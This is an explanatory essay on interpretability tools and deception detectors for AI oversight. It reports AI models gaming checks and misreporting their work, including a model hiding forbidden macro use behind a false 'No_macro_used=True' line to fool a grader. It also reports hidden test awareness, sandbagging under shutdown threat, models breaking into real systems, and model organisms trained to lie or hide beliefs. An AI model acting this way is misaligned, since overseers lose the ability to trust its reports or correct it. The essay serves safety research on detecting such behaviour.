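The first is the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and turns its own final vector into a guess. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the guess, training tries to make this error small:

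‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the original activation. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's prediction is to the original.

Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for ordinary text. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the point where the text breaks off. After this training, the pair accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

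A sentence can express relationships that a list of features leaves out, such as who plans to hide what from whom. The verbalizer isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, which may also help explain why auditors with an NLA could find the idea behind the chocolate recipes, while the SAE showed only the recipes.

The error term does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code that carries the information in odd wording. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. In early experiments without the summaries, though, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

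### Suspicions that Opus 4.6 kept to itself

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning in the published transcript never suggests that the situation might be a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

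To measure how common such suspicions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and had another model grade the NLA's descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never voiced a suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

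Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its beliefs. Steering the model towards the idea that it was being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it the other way lowered the measure. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in each. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to the model's belief that it is being tested.

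The percentages mean little because the threshold of one token out of 50 is arbitrary. If signs of suspicion appeared at only 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 39% of the time. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because the sample often missed the short passage where the model expressed it.

In one case during training, Claude Mythos Preview concealed its use of a macro, a small program that automates steps in other software. Its instructions ruled out macros, but it wrote a script that used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. Its written output didn't explain why. The NLA's descriptions showed the model reasoning about someone who would grade the work and treating the line as a trick to mislead them.

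A careful reader could have spotted the false line without an NLA. The NLA adds a motive, which would make the line strategic deception rather than just a mistake, but the motive is the hardest part to check.

In a simpler experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one of the NLA's descriptions. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, so the description captured something that affected the answer. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce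 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Descriptions with invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description wrongly included a claim that the passage mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were related to the text, and claims about the text's general subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations.

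Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to tell whether a particular claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, so more training of the same kind may not remove them.

These checks cover claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. They don't show how often an NLA invents a thought. The verbalizer is a capable language model, and it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the verbalizer may make up the reasoning overseers are trying to monitor. A false report of a plan to betray them would be a serious error, and they would have no passage to check it against.

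NLAs are also slow. They take about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so reading an agent's whole 5,000-token transcript would take 2.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript this way. A probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation.

### Words a model is ready to say

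The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), produces single words. It asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. To find out, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activation h at one layer would change the final layer's vector at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

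J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

They then use J as a shortcut past the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranking tokens serve as a short description of the activation. Averaging over many prompts picks out the topics the model could generally produce text about, regardless of its output on any one occasion.

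When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "fake" when the model hadn't written anything so explicit. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code.

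The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "secretly", so it doesn't cover a plan to wait until the weekend review is over. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version that discards noisy parts of the average and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic’s request, an outside researcher reproduced the main findings on a Qwen model. The reviewer expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also expects misses and many false positives. Just ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough to build the lens.

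### Reasons to keep sparse autoencoders

SAEs are no longer the only way to explore a model without labels, since the lens and NLAs can also do it. Single neurons may also be more useful than earlier work suggested. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods.

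An SAE still has a combination of strengths that these alternatives don't fully match. It can process every token of a long transcript, which an NLA can't, and it isn't limited to concepts with a one-word name. Its features also stay the same from one transcript to the next, so overseers can count them and see what changes during training.

SAEs can also help check the tools that produce text. An SAE performs a simple calculation on the activation, so it is much less able to make up an explanation than a language model is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific. In the rigged-tool case, an attribution graph built from features confirmed the NLA's explanation. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, and a method that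 doesn't depend on words might still detect it.

Researchers can also use steering to check an NLA's explanation. If the explanation attributes an action to a wish to deceive a grader, they can look for matching features, suppress them and see whether the action changes. They can run similar tests by editing the NLA's description, but then the same tool produces both the explanation and the evidence for it.

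The methods therefore seem most useful in sequence. Researchers can use an NLA or a lens to form a hypothesis about what a model is thinking, test it with features and steering, and then use a probe to check every token for the confirmed pattern. They still have to run the slow tools on the right transcript first.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It now tries to solve specific safety problems and measures progress on tasks with clear results. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail.

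Anthropic described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work by splitting them into interpretable components, and SAEs were built for that purpose. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites the recent incidents and Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

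*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability this way. Methods that aim at understanding require extra work but must compete with methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. The objection is fairly weak for harmful prompts or sabotage in progress, because a detector that works is useful even if no one understands it. It is stronger for a treacherous turn, because there are no real examples to test a detector on.

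## How a detector can be tested before a treacherous turn has been seen

Nobody has recorded a treacherous turn, so researchers test detectors on substitutes, such as models told to lie or trained to keep a secret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is often unclear whether these substitutes involve strategic deception at all. They consider this the main obstacle to progress on detectors.

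### What a test needs

To measure how often a detector catches deception and raises false alarms, researchers need transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For strategic deception, the label depends on what the model believed and wanted. Biologists face the same problem with animals, but they can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate) and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation the model only writes, so researchers have no separate action to compare with its words.

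The argument's last premise is that existing examples of deception are ambiguous. A deceptive act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex too.

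A harder case is a model that learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing applicants of certain nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. The change in language could be a plan to conceal something or a habit of phrasing, and the summaries would look the same either way.

Smith and colleagues don't claim that detectors fail. Their conclusion is that nobody can currently show that one works on the cases that matter.

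### A guard under the White House and a model called Qwen

Their case studies show two more sources of ambiguity, role-play and changed beliefs. In a role-play prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a breach to hide. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would label as dishonest, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a thriller, with the agent snapping to attention with adrenaline in his veins.

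Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All but one rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. They also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, and it often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always described itself as Gemini again. Gemini may therefore have said false things as part of a role, without trying to deceive anyone. But it may have considered whether the scenario was real only once someone asked.

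They then told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Alibaba's Qwen. This time, inviting it to stop role-playing had little effect, and it reverted only when given strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", it dropped the role easily. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini took to be true about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

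A detector's score depends on how the test statements are labelled. Suppose a detector flags 2 of 100 statements in which Gemini claims to be Qwen. If those statements are lies, the detector catches only 2% of them and is useless, but if they are sincere, its false-alarm rate is 2%, which is fairly good. The experiment was modelled on the convincing game, so the modest scores of classifiers on that test may be partly due to the labels.

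### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient. The most popular is to look for statements that the model itself believes are false, without considering its intentions. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategies, and a detector for them could also check a model's answers to follow-up questions. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and role-play and reflexes still cause the same problems.

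Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is rarely in doubt. But deception that the model never wrote down is labelled as honest, so a detector that only recognises written admissions of intent gets a perfect score.

Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it. This training changes the model's behaviour but may not change its beliefs, so researchers have to check that the model holds the belief, which is harder the better the model hides it. Smith and colleagues see promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a secret belief about the user's gender that changes how the model writes.

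Studying agents in realistic tasks gives better evidence of what they believe, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But there are also more possible explanations for an agent's behavior in these tasks, and current models may not deceive strategically in them.

The remaining option is to train the detector on simple lies and hope it also detects complex ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work. But a developer asked to pause a deployment because the detector has gone off will want evidence that it can detect complex lies.

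### Why some researchers are more hopeful

Researchers who remain optimistic mostly rely on testing detectors with known falsehoods. They argue that for many factual claims, one can measure whether a model believes the claim by asking about it in many contexts and checking that the answers agree. If the model then asserts the opposite, a detector should be able to flag it, whatever the model's motive. This argument works well for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities, but it is weaker for a model's claims about its own aims, because a scheming model would give the same false answer in every context.

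*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives a reason to expect a signal of deception in a model's activations. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only when it won't be caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth it is hiding and of the fact that it is hiding it. On this view, the most dangerous deception should be easier to detect than a reflex. That is plausible for a model that is lying, but not for a schemer that is still doing honest work. The paper also acknowledges that detectors that read activations may work less well in new settings than detectors that read text.

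The same team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny doing so unless the user gives a password. Because the model can admit the habit, the team thinks it reasonable to say the model knows about it. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the model must know it is lying while it is lying. By that standard, its denial without the password might not be a lie.

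The difference between deceiving and playing a deceiver may not matter for safety unless a model would drop the role when real people could get hurt, as a human actor would if the theatre caught fire. In the hacking incidents of 2026, models that described their surroundings as simulated still broke into real systems. Testing whether a model would drop the role requires a situation that it believes is real, which is difficult to create because models so often suspect a test.

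### Lies that a detector was not trained on

Three projects in 2026 tried to build better tests. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions between the answers. In one setting, a chess-playing model read that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high, and then missed a checkmate in two moves.

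GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. For one type of sycophancy, 46% changed. In a small check of its labels, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples but on only 60% of the examples from games.

Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking an untrained model. The detectors had apparently learned what each setting looks like, since one trained on one kind of claimed inability worked well on the chess players, who were also feigning inability, while those trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

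The labels may partly explain the poor result. Some examples taught the model that the starred option is always correct, and it then chose a wrong starred answer and gave other reasons for its choice. If the process that produces the explanation has no access to the star's effect, the model is making up a reason rather than lying, as Haiku did when it explained its arithmetic. A detector can't learn what lies have in common if many of the examples aren't lies. The study also trained models to judge transcripts, so its result doesn't directly apply to detectors that read activations.

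### Models that were shown to believe otherwise

Cooney and colleagues focused mostly on the labels. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many of these use Llama 3.3 70B, which, when unmodified, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17 to 27% of questions. Several of the experiments on deception features also used this model.

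For their own 13 model organisms, the researchers kept only training examples whose written reasoning made the hidden belief clear. They tested some of the organisms on tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should choose feminine word endings when it translates "I was very pleased" into French. Organisms built from one base model used the trained gender in 60% of such cases, and those built from the other did so in 78%. Models trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

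They compared these organisms with models that were told to lie about trivia. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
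| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained models, the probe on the answer itself still ranks lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its yes-or-no classifications are close to guesses. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. Overseers could adjust the threshold if they had labelled examples, but they have none before a treacherous turn has been seen.

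A miscalibrated threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error in Apollo Research's earlier probe, the probe's catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had chosen cases where the belief was visible in that reasoning. This selection bias is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires detecting the lie by another method first. The test set therefore can't include a lie or plan that leaves no other trace.

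The study's most hopeful result is that when models lied on request, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Whether this also holds for lies that models were trained to tell is unknown, since all the organisms came from two closely related models with 27 billion parameters.

### A judge that knows the answer

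In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to build the best lie detector. The research group EleutherAI came second on both public leaderboards. Detectors on both could question the suspect model and use a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and those on one could also read the suspect's internals.

EleutherAI's detector that did not use the suspect model's internals averaged an AUROC of 0.926, and the one that did averaged 0.945. The difference is weak evidence that activations help, because the second detector mainly added the suspect model's own verdict on its transcript. It used a probe only when the transcript contained tool use and no factual claim that the judge could check. The organisers' baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64. EleutherAI later ran five of its own probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each scored lies significantly lower than honest answers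 on at least one dataset.

The judge did so well partly because it could check facts. To show how much this helps, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." to all of them. The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the rest, but its wording gives no clue as to which. Three judges still told them apart with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Classifying the replies only by whether a judge could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82, since models trained on similar text tend to know similar things.

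A judge can use general knowledge to check trivia answers, but not to tell whether another model is waiting to betray its overseers. A high score in a trivia competition is therefore weak evidence that the judge can detect hidden aims. EleutherAI also points out that an agent can mislead people during long tasks by leaving things out, without making any clearly false claim that a benchmark could label.

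None of the three projects reports results for SAE features. Cundy and Gleave (2025) did build a detector from SAE features in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, but that detector generally did worse than one that used raw activations.

### Tests that don't need a label for every lie

Smith and colleagues suggest testing detectors in games where lying helps players win. If two equally good players each win half the time, and one starts winning more after getting a lie detector, the detector is useful. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which statements were lies. Over 400 games, chance alone typically moves the win rate by about 2.5 points, so a rise from 50% to 55% would be reasonable evidence. But the detector must not simply recognise players' roles, as it could in Werewolf, and it should help more than reading the players' written reasoning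 does.

About 25 researchers discussed such designs at a meeting in February 2026. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that people working on detectors must explain how they know whether a model is lying. Their favourite test was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. They rated simple transcripts of models told to lie among the least informative tests, although much of the existing evidence comes from such transcripts.

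A contest tests a detector against an opponent who is trying to beat it, which is closer to a treacherous turn than a fixed set of lies is. But the result depends on how good the opponent is, and a small team with a modest budget may not produce anything as hard to detect as an aim that emerges while a developer trains a frontier model.

### Ten deceptive transcripts in a million

Even a detector that passes such tests may be impractical, because deception may be very rare. Suppose 10 transcripts in a million are deceptive. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts finds 9 or 10 of the deceptive ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. About one flag in 1,050 is correct. If each flag took an hour to review, one person working full time would need about five years to review them all.

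To bring the false alarms down to 10, the detector can wrongly flag no more than 0.001% of honest transcripts. About half the flags would then be real. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.001%, researchers would need to test about 300,000 honest transcripts without a single false alarm. EleutherAI's collection has 6,168 examples in total. Testing the catch rate takes far fewer cases. Catching 59 out of 59 would give 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 95%, but the cases would have to be treacherous turns, and nobody has an example of one.

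False-alarm rates also rise when a detector moves to new data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set linear probes to catch 90% of deceptive responses. Probes trained on the same kind of data as the test data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

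Follow-up checks can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, requiring both to go off leaves about 100 false alarms and still catches 9 of the 10 deceptive transcripts. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain. Two features from the same SAE, or two probes trained on the same examples, probably share many mistakes. A probe and a person who looks at what the agent did to its files are more likely to make different mistakes.

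A slower check also depends on there being evidence to find. An investigator can confirm that a flagged agent has already copied data or altered a log. But if the agent has only planned to act later, there may be no outside evidence, and the investigator has to choose between the detector's output and the model's denial.

Repeated signals help if they are common enough. An honest model would set off the 1% detector about 10,000 times in a million transcripts, give or take about 100 by chance. Ten deceptive transcripts would add about nine flags, too few to notice in the total. If the model considered its plan in 1% of transcripts, there would be about 9,400 extra flags, nearly double the expected number. Overseers could then conclude that something was wrong with the model without knowing which flags were real, as long as they knew how many flags an honest model would produce on the same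 work.

### What silence is worth

If a detector finds nothing, the model may be honest, or it may have a plan that the detector can't recognise. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden plan, and a 50% chance that their detector can recognise such a plan. They check so many transcripts that a working detector would certainly have flagged a hidden plan, and it flags nothing. The chance of a hidden plan is now 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Checking more transcripts with the same detector won't lower it further; only better evidence that the detector works would.

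Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the argument about missing labels, wrote in 2025 that interpretability may well be able to show that a model is misaligned, but that proving the absence of deception seems extremely hard. SAEs and transcoders miss things, and researchers have no ground truth against which to measure what is missing. It is also unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. Nanda guesses that deception would be found in the tidy, interpretable part of a model rather than in its long tail of odd heuristics, but he isn't sure.

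One reply is that if researchers really understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. This wouldn't be safe with today's SAEs, because running a model on SAE reconstructions keeps the exact strength of every feature, and those strengths could carry information that the labels don't describe.

When a detector flags nothing, the result is even harder to interpret if the model was trained against that detector. Cundy and Gleave found that training a model against a lie detector can make it either honest or evasive.

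Nanda doesn't think tests of behaviour are reliable enough either, so he wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. Probes, which take little compute, would run all the time, and slower methods would examine what they flag. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes himself as a convert to probes and calls for a portfolio of methods. A layer that misses a lot can still be useful if it misses different things from the others. Two layers that each miss 20% of hidden plans would together miss 4% if their failures were independent.
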